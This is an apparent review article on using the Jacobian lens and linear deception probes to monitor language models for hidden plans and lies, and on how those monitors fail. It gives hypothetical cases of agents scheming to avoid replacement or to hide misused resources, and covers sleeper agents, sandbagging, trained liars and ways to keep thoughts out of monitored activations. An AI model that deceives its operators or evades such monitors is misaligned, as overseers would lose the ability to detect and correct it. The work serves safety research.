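Researchers had three advantages in the game studies. They knew the goal, such as checkmate or boxes on targets. They could list the possible actions, which in Sokoban are only moves in four directions. They could also get the correct answer from an annotated puzzle or by watching the rest of the game. The rhyme studies had similar advantages, since a pronunciation dictionary can show whether two words rhyme.

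Suppose that an agent running a company's servers intends to keep one machine for its own use and tell its operators that it has shut the machine down. A Sokoban probe chooses among five answers for each square (four directions or "never"), but this agent acts by writing commands and messages of any kind, so no such list covers everything it might do to keep the server. Researchers could use broad categories, such as deleting records or making a false report, but they would miss plans that fit none of them.

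Bush and colleagues labelled their data with what the agent went on to do, whether or not it was the best solution. Researchers could label recordings of a server agent in the same way, but only if some of them already contained deception that somebody had noticed. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because they would have struggled to demonstrate look-ahead along a different line without knowing the line. An auditor looking for an unknown plan faces the same difficulty.

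The loss of a known goal seems the most serious. The operators know what they asked the agent to do, but not what else it may be trying to achieve, and unless they suspect a particular goal they can't choose categories or label recordings. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may drive behaviour without producing any token that reveals it. They suggest finding a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and tracing back from that direction. This would help once someone had picked out a suspicious action. The difficulty has little to do with the plan's complexity, since even a two-step plan could go unnoticed if nobody thought to look for it.

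## Is deliberate reasoning easier to read than automatic processing?

In Anthropic's Claude models, deliberate reasoning is easier to read than automatic processing, up to a point. When a model has to combine facts in a way specific to the prompt, the intermediate results tend to appear inside it as words that researchers can list and swap for others. Much routine processing doesn't use these words. This is the best evidence against the weak claim, that methods do worse as a computation involves more steps. The tool that produced this evidence also doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Having to do so was the main obstacle to finding a hidden plan.

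Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare these words to the "global workspace" of neuroscience. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and reasoning. The comparison raises questions about consciousness, but the safety argument depends only on the functional claim that the words a model could report are also the ones it reasons with.

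### From a Jacobian to a list of words

A transformer scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. This works near the output, but the top-scoring tokens often make no sense at earlier layers, which encode information differently.

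The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the earlier activation into the final layer's terms. Suppose researchers change the activation h at layer ℓ by a tiny amount δ. The final activation then changes by about J × δ. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation moves per unit change in each number of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt. Strengthening "spider" might favour "silk" in a text about webs and "eight" in a quiz about legs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

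J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. One-off effects like "silk" and "eight" largely cancel out. What remains is the tendency that the contexts share, which is to say "spider" sooner or later. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

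The same calculation gives every token its own direction at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of a token w as

score(w) = d(w) · h / r

Here d(w) is the token's unembedding row mapped back to layer ℓ through the averaged Jacobian, and r is a scale shared by all tokens. The J-lens is therefore like a set of linear probes, one for each token, obtained without training on labelled examples.

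Researchers could instead use the tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) suggests this is because a trained map learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including the results of later computation, while a tiny nudge is too small to set off that computation.

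The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough token directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by mixing a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the part that a short list of words can account for. This part never explains more than 10% of the variation in activations, and it has recognisable content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

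A word can rank high in the lens's list without belonging to this mixture. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's visibility in the lens and its weight in the mixture. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

When the model reads the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

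On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Earlier studies of two-step questions could often read the intermediate concept but found weaker evidence that models used it.

The "spider" direction might work only because it already contains a little of "eight". If so, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses "spider" before it works out "eight".

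The researchers also tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of the concept would have the same effect. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. Only 10–15% of that direction's variance lay in the J-space. Across 90 prompts, swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space content fixed, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had come from changing the J-space in later layers.

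The J-lens also showed longer computations. Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively deeper layers. Cross-layer transcoders can merge a chain like this into a single step, so the J-lens may do better where attribution graphs lose information.

The lens also picked up a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" before the next line began, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it. Most Qwen-3 couplets failed this backward condition, but the soldier couplet is a single example from a much larger model.

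### Which computations bypass the J-space?

To compare deliberate and automatic processing directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a recognisable language and set it different tasks on the same text, swapping "Spanish" for "French" each time. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It also still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted, although the swap had made the surrounding language "French" too. The results were similar across eight passages.

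The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. So, as with probes, a monitor could detect a concept that the model isn't using.

In a second experiment, the lens showed the relevant information only when a question called for it. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to track the length of each line. While the model did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

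They then removed the J-space more broadly. At each position, they deleted the ten most active token directions across a band of layers, except those for the ten words the model was most likely to output. This was meant to affect the model's reasoning rather than its speech. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on multi-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its working.

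The tasks don't divide neatly into automatic and deliberate. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The spared tasks mostly require the model to choose or copy an answer, while the tasks where performance fell require it to produce one, so some of the damage may reflect difficulty in producing words rather than in reasoning. The Spanish experiment counts against this explanation, since continuing a passage also requires producing words, but it swapped one concept rather than removing ten.

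Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic processing would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the interesting question would be which dangerous behaviours count as automatic.

### Would a new scheme be easier to see than a habit?

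Suppose an agent that handles a company's payments learns that its operators plan to replace it, and works out that delaying an audit would prevent this. It wasn't trained to delay audits, so it has to connect the audit, the replacement and its own access to the files, and pass each result to the next computation. If the findings on Claude carry over, words like "replace" and "delay" should appear in the lens before the agent acts.

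If training had rewarded a different agent thousands of times for leaving failed payments out of its reports, the agent might leave them out as automatically as Claude continues a Spanish text in Spanish. This would be the easier computation by the usual measures, with fewer steps and less structure, but it would be harder to see with the J-lens.

Nanda gives a reason to expect this difference. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before the context determines which fact is needed. Many circuits may produce the concept "basketball" and many may use it, so it is efficient for them all to represent it with the same direction. But if only one circuit writes a concept and only one reads it, as could happen with a well-practised habit, they can use a format that no other circuit uses.

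Based on their results, Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behaviour might become a fixed circuit after enough reinforcement, and they decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Other methods might still detect such a behaviour, as linear probes did with the sleeper agents' trigger, but in that case the researchers knew what to look for.

The prediction about habits has had little direct testing, and one early result points against it. In one of the alignment tests, the lens showed more deception-related words after a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning than before. The model may not have practised enough for the words to disappear, or cheating on varied tasks may still require deliberate reasoning.

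A scheming model might also try to keep its thoughts out of the J-space, but Claude is bad at doing this on request. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden one appeared among the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. A gentler instruction to ignore the concept worked better, but the concept still appeared more often than when nobody had mentioned it. A model that fails to suppress a thought on request might still learn to do so under training pressure.

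A training experiment on Haiku 4.5 provides some evidence that readable words can influence whether a model is honest. The researchers trained it to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. The training lowered average dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Deleting 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

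In this case, the improvement depended on words that researchers could read. Nanda thinks the experiment provides little evidence about the J-lens theory in particular, because other theories of how models work could have motivated it. The experiment also concerns reasons for honesty, and reasons for deception may not be as visible. If training a model to talk about ethics puts ethical words into the J-space, then training it never to talk about deception might remove words about deception from the J-space and leave the deception in place.

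### What a list of words leaves out

The swap experiments show that a small part of an activation can carry most of a concept's effect, so the J-space's small share of the variance is not a decisive objection. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the features outside the J-space are mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. But 30% of the two-step swaps failed even in the best models, and because the J-space's share is so small, there could still be a lot of computation that the lens doesn't capture.

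To test whether one concept can serve many purposes, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the tokens for number words.

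The vocabulary also limits which concepts the lens can show. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words that a reader must combine, and a plan with no short name might not appear recognisably at all. Nanda's work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much the lens's output depends on the tokenizer. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", and these tended to appear on ambiguous sentences. When Nanda and two collaborators pushed activations away from these tokens, Qwen missed puns more often, such as one about a boiled egg being "hard to beat". He suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar concepts but no single token that would reveal them.

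For detecting deception, the most worrying gap concerns relations, since a list of words doesn't say who is deceiving whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the J-space as a bag of concepts and leave open whether it has more structure. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, with pairs of sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. They trained linear probes on activations at the end of the sentence to identify each person's role:

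| What the probe reads | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 98–99% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 95–98% |
| Random slice of the same size as the J-space part | 59–64% |
| J-space part | 57–59% |

Guessing scores 50%, so the J-space part carried almost no information about roles, less than a random slice did. A monitor that reads only the lens's words would miss a distinction that the model represents.

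However, the probes did not learn to identify who did what in general. Probes trained on some pairs of people and tested on another pair scored below chance at the same position, even with the full activation. The order of the task may also matter, because the models read each sentence before the question about it and so did not yet need to use the roles. In the Claude experiments, line lengths appeared in the lens only when a question required them. A model that is deceiving someone would need to keep track of who is deceiving whom, so putting the question first would make the test more informative.

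The J-space may also matter for roles in some models. In the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, deleting the ten most active J-space directions at a person's name cut accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a matched recall task stayed at 92%. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Dawlah and colleagues can't tell whether model size or instruction tuning explains the difference.

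### Do the results hold outside Claude?

Anthropic invited Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, to review the work, and he tried to replicate it on Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts the main scientific claim, that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and considers the J-lens a rough but useful tool for studying it. In Qwen, he found English intermediate concepts behind answers in other languages and could change the answers by swapping those concepts. Swapping the word that Qwen was about to report had a weak effect in the right direction. He could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which he thinks could be because he made mistakes in his setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

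On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked on Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, Qwen may combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the request for a capital and get Paris directly, without first identifying France. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy to require a real second step. The depth comparison is evidence against this shortcut in Sonnet 4.5, but a successful swap alone does not rule it out.

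Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated eleven groups of experiments on the same Qwen model. The two-step swap succeeded in 52% of trials, and swapping one concept across many questions worked 42% of the time, close to Claude's 40%. The name of a passage's language was readable only when the task needed it, but the length of a line rarely appeared, even when the question asked for it. Qwen never reported a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations, whereas Sonnet 4.5 did in most trials.

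Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that produces them, and classes the J-lens as a method for finding variables. In the arithmetic example, it shows 21 and then 42, but not how the network doubles a number. The evidence that deliberate reasoning is more readable therefore concerns reading variables and showing that the model uses them, and doesn't suggest that deliberate algorithms are easier to explain.

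He also expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it at the start of an investigation to come up with new explanations for strange behaviour, which he would then want to confirm with other methods. The lens at least needs little data or computing power. Nanda's version used only 25 short passages, and *JLence*, an independent reproduction, ran on a Mac with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

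### Idle thoughts and distant plans

Wang and Reid argue that the J-lens cannot detect content that a model is holding but not currently using, because it measures influence on the output. An agent could then carry an intention for some time without any sign of it in the lens. They base this partly on a test in which they named a category and asked models to think of a member of it. The concept did not appear in the lens for any of the three models they studied.

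This claim seems too strong because the averaged Jacobian is fixed in advance, so a concept can appear in the lens whenever the model stores it in the usual direction, even if it isn't affecting the current output. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of its lens. "Spanish" appeared even in tasks that didn't use that concept. The lens probably misses only content that a model stores in a different form until it needs it, as it may have done with line lengths.

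A related limit concerns distance. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse what the averaged Jacobian represents. Let f(h) be the average of the model's final activations from the current position onwards. If activations followed a normal distribution, then

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side, where Cov means covariance, is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. The lens would then be the best linear prediction of what the model will represent just before it produces output. But real activations aren't normally distributed and networks aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the resulting errors were larger in layers further from the output, which may explain why the lens fails in early layers. Those layers could contain concepts that the lens distorts too much for us to recognize.

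Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each position influences each later one:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)‖²

A small fraction of the pairs of positions accounted for most of the total. Many linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence much of the text or draw on much of it. So although the J-lens averages over all later positions, it mostly reflects the words about to come and a few pivotal positions. Keeping only the most influential 20% of pairs made intermediate concepts visible in more places on average across six tasks, but not on multi-hop questions.

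An agent's plan may matter only thousands of tokens after the agent forms it. Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on passages of 128 tokens, so the average couldn't include any influence over a longer distance. The lens may detect a plan each time the agent consults it, but if the agent stores the plan in a form that has little effect on nearby words, the lens may not detect it until shortly before the agent acts.

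Reasoning can also be hard to read in models that loop activations back through the same layers. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times before each token, and asked it for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. A standard J-lens, aimed at the final output, showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, "Italy" appeared from the second loop onwards. Interventions could also mislead. Swapping a concept in one loop changed the answer in only 21–29% of trials, because later loops could rebuild the original concept from the prompt or because the answer had already settled. Keeping the swap in place through the remaining loops raised this to 38%.

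## Do deception probes detect strategy or only simple falsehood?

Deception probes can detect simple falsehoods, especially in settings close to their training data, but nobody knows whether they detect strategy. Their scores usually fall when a model lies without being told to, although one large 2026 study got good results on such lies with more data and more elaborate probes. Strategic deception is harder to test because researchers have no examples of it they can confidently label.

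### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. It is an ordinary linear probe with unusual training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it into a conversation as if the model had written it.
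2. Do this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Discard the last five tokens of the statement and save the activations at the others.
4. Train the probe to predict which instruction came before the statement.

Both versions contain the same statement, cut off at roughly "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues describe this change as the intent to deceive, but it might also be a trace of the word "deceptive" in the prompt, or of playing a dishonest character. The training data can't separate these possibilities.

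To score a new reply, researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 1% of replies in ordinary chats exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on much richer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip, against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a safety test. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

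In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The method averages over each reply before setting the threshold, but the code pooled the tokens of all the replies and took the 99th percentile. When they set the threshold as described, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe also flags honest text as deceptive, particularly fiction and role-play. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a model departing from what its role calls for, which here was protecting the company.

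### AUC and false alarms

Most studies of deception probes report AUC (also written AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Ignoring ties, it has a simple meaning:

AUC = probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one

Suppose a probe scores three honest replies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three deceptive replies 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

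AUC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, so a probe can have a high AUC and still miss most lies at the low false-alarm rate a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by AI agents. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, and even that rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 neutral turns.

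That test also provides little evidence about the liar's own state, because the agents were Gemini models and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The result shows that another model can pick up signs of falsification from the text.

### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what makes a deception probe work. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, no other factor accounted for more than 3%. These shares depend partly on how widely the study varied each factor, and it compared only three layers on Gemma. Still, replacing facts about animals with facts about history seems to matter far less than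 replacing "tell a white lie" with "conceal what you know".

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, forgery and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| One probe, chosen for the best average | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

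The results in the last row are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probes after seeing the results, so luck as well as a good match could help a probe win. To check for this, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets built around a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Matching therefore helps, but it requires knowing what kind of deception to expect.

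The gains were smallest on the simplest lies. On a dataset of straightforward lies that the prompt had asked for, the AUC rose from 0.984 to 0.985. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.518, close to chance, to 0.657.

Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the low scores don't mean that the models lacked readable information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained on examples from those tests scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

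Restricting the role-play probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions could close most of the gap, but choosing them required labelled examples from the new scenario, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar kind of deception. When a language model chose the directions from written descriptions instead, the score rose to 0.881 on one insider-trading test but reached only 0.662 on sandbagging.

### Reflexes and strategies

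In 2024, Anthropic used an even simpler probe on its sleeper agents, which write insecure code when they see a trigger date. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and subtracted the activations for the answer "yes". They then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in the resulting direction. The probe built from this single pair had an AUC of 99.3%, without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

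Other directions worked almost as well. Directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The activations differed so much between prompts that would and wouldn't produce insecure code that many methods could detect the difference. Anthropic's researchers warn that inserting the backdoor may have created this signal, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might not have it.

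Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such cases may say little about strategic deception. They adapt a scale from research on animals:

- **Passive deception** requires no action. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever a predator believes.
- **Conditioned deception** is a response to a cue. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has got it into the garden before.
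- **Strategic deception** depends on the effect the deceiver expects to have on someone's beliefs, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

One way to tell a habit from a strategy is to change what the target believes. A dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical is probably following a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by altering its prompt, but the results can be ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that assessed loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or may simply have learned to write about some applicants more harshly.

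Role-play adds a second problem. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt gives the model the name Alpha and an elaborate persona. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the experimenters supply both the role and the objective, so the lie doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. Smith and colleagues examine another test where a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a scene. When they asked the model who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

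Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake. In that case, a researcher who compared this with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly label it a lie, and would mark a probe as wrong for correctly not flagging it.

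### Five ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each of them useful but insufficient.

Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, rather than for strategic deception specifically. Examples of such statements are easier to produce than examples of deception, and a monitor could ask a suspected deceiver follow-up questions until the model had to make one. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes, and they would have to decide whether a character's lines in a story count as falsehoods.

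Researchers can label a model's responses as honest or deceptive by reading its written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, but this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A probe might then learn to recognise text about deceiving people rather than deception itself, and a test that uses the same labels couldn't reveal the mistake. More capable models may also be able to deceive without writing down their reasoning.

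A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular flaw, such as keeping a secret. Training shapes what a model does, so it may produce an automatic response without the belief that was supposed to go with it. If researchers also train the model never to reveal the belief, they lose the easiest way to check that it exists.

In ordinary use, an agent that deletes a file and then denies it gives stronger evidence of deception than a chatbot that contradicts itself. However, real incidents have many possible explanations, including confusion and habits from training. Smith and colleagues also think that current models may not deceive strategically at all in ordinary use.

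A probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not predict that it will fail, but they argue that nobody can check without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. Without those examples, a probe that worked would be hard to tell apart from one that didn't. Smith and colleagues conclude that the reliability of deception probes on strategic deception is untested.

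### Lies without instructions

According to *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), most tests of internal monitors have used deception that researchers induced, or have not involved agents. Several 2026 studies come closer to the cases that matter, but none has examples of clearly strategic deception.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows that a high overall score can hide poor detection of some lies. Detectors for lies in chat replies had an AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but these figures pooled lies that followed an added instruction with lies that didn't. On lies without the added instruction, the detectors did little better than guessing. At the threshold in use, they flagged 9% of those lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

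*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a much smaller fall. Each prompt to Llama 3.1 70B contained a fact and a description of a situation. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. Probes trained on instructed lies transferred fairly well to uninstructed ones, and transfer in the other direction was almost perfect (0.999).

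The directions for the two kinds of lie partly overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. But a probe trained on instructed lies to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Cooney and colleagues tested lies that came from training. They built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and checked that each one held the belief it denied. One kind believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

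| Study | AUC on instructed lies | AUC on other lies |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | 0.90–1.00 | 0.53–0.72 (no added instruction) |
| Luikham | 1.00 | 0.92 (incentive only) |
| Cooney and colleagues, with the Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 (trained to lie) |

The rows use different models and data, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did worse in practice than its AUC suggests. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its scores still partly distinguished lies from honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary chats was in the wrong place to separate them.

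To test whether training caused the probe's failure, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in. The probe still scored 0.5, so here at least, it failed on this kind of lie with or without the training. Their own probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.65 across the trained models, so training may have made those lies harder for it to detect.

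A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected lies where the written reasoning revealed what the model believed.

Probes can sometimes detect falsehoods that a model wasn't instructed to tell. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they appear to have the knowledge. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers. That self-judging method came close to the results of an uncensored model.

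Probes in these tests often score lower on other lies than on instructed ones, though the size of the drop varies, but the tests don't show that strategic lies are harder to detect than simple ones. The censored answers could be a trained reflex on certain subjects, and Luikham's incentives came from fictional scenarios. The wording and labeling method also change with the kind of lie, and any of these could lower a probe's score. To isolate the effect of strategy, researchers would need to compare a reflexive lie and a strategic lie told by the same model, about the same fact, in similar wording.

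### More data and identical denials

Weak results may also reflect small datasets and simple probes. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half honest and half false, from 28 sources. The context alone is nearly always enough to tell whether a statement is false, as when a tool returns an error and the model says that everything worked. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers, across all tokens of the final exchange.

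They tested it on agents carrying out computer tasks. Some agents were also instructed to complete a hidden side task, so the sabotage was not their own initiative. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "Yes" and "No". In a set of 14 scenarios, their strongest probes had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The comparison left out some commercial monitors because they blocked too many requests.

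Another experiment comes closer to showing that a probe can detect something the text does not reveal. Two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, so its denials were lies and the other's were honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure, and the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

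The two organisms are different networks, so a probe might have picked up some other difference between them. That explanation is less likely because the probes could also separate a model's true hidden goal from goals it did not have, with AUCs of up to 99.7%. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes are highly effective in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues found poor performance. The earlier results therefore reflect the limits of particular probes and do not show that the information was missing.

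Simple linear probes still look unreliable outside their training data. EleutherAI, an AI research group, entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 and afterwards tested its linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets and worse than chance on others. The group's strongest entry relied mainly on a second model that read the transcript and checked the claims against its own knowledge.

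That second approach can succeed without access to the suspect's beliefs. EleutherAI built a test in which a model answered 120 trivia questions by saying it didn't know, although it knew the answers to half of them. Three judges that saw only the text still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because models tend to know the same things. High scores on detecting factual lies may therefore come from knowing the facts.

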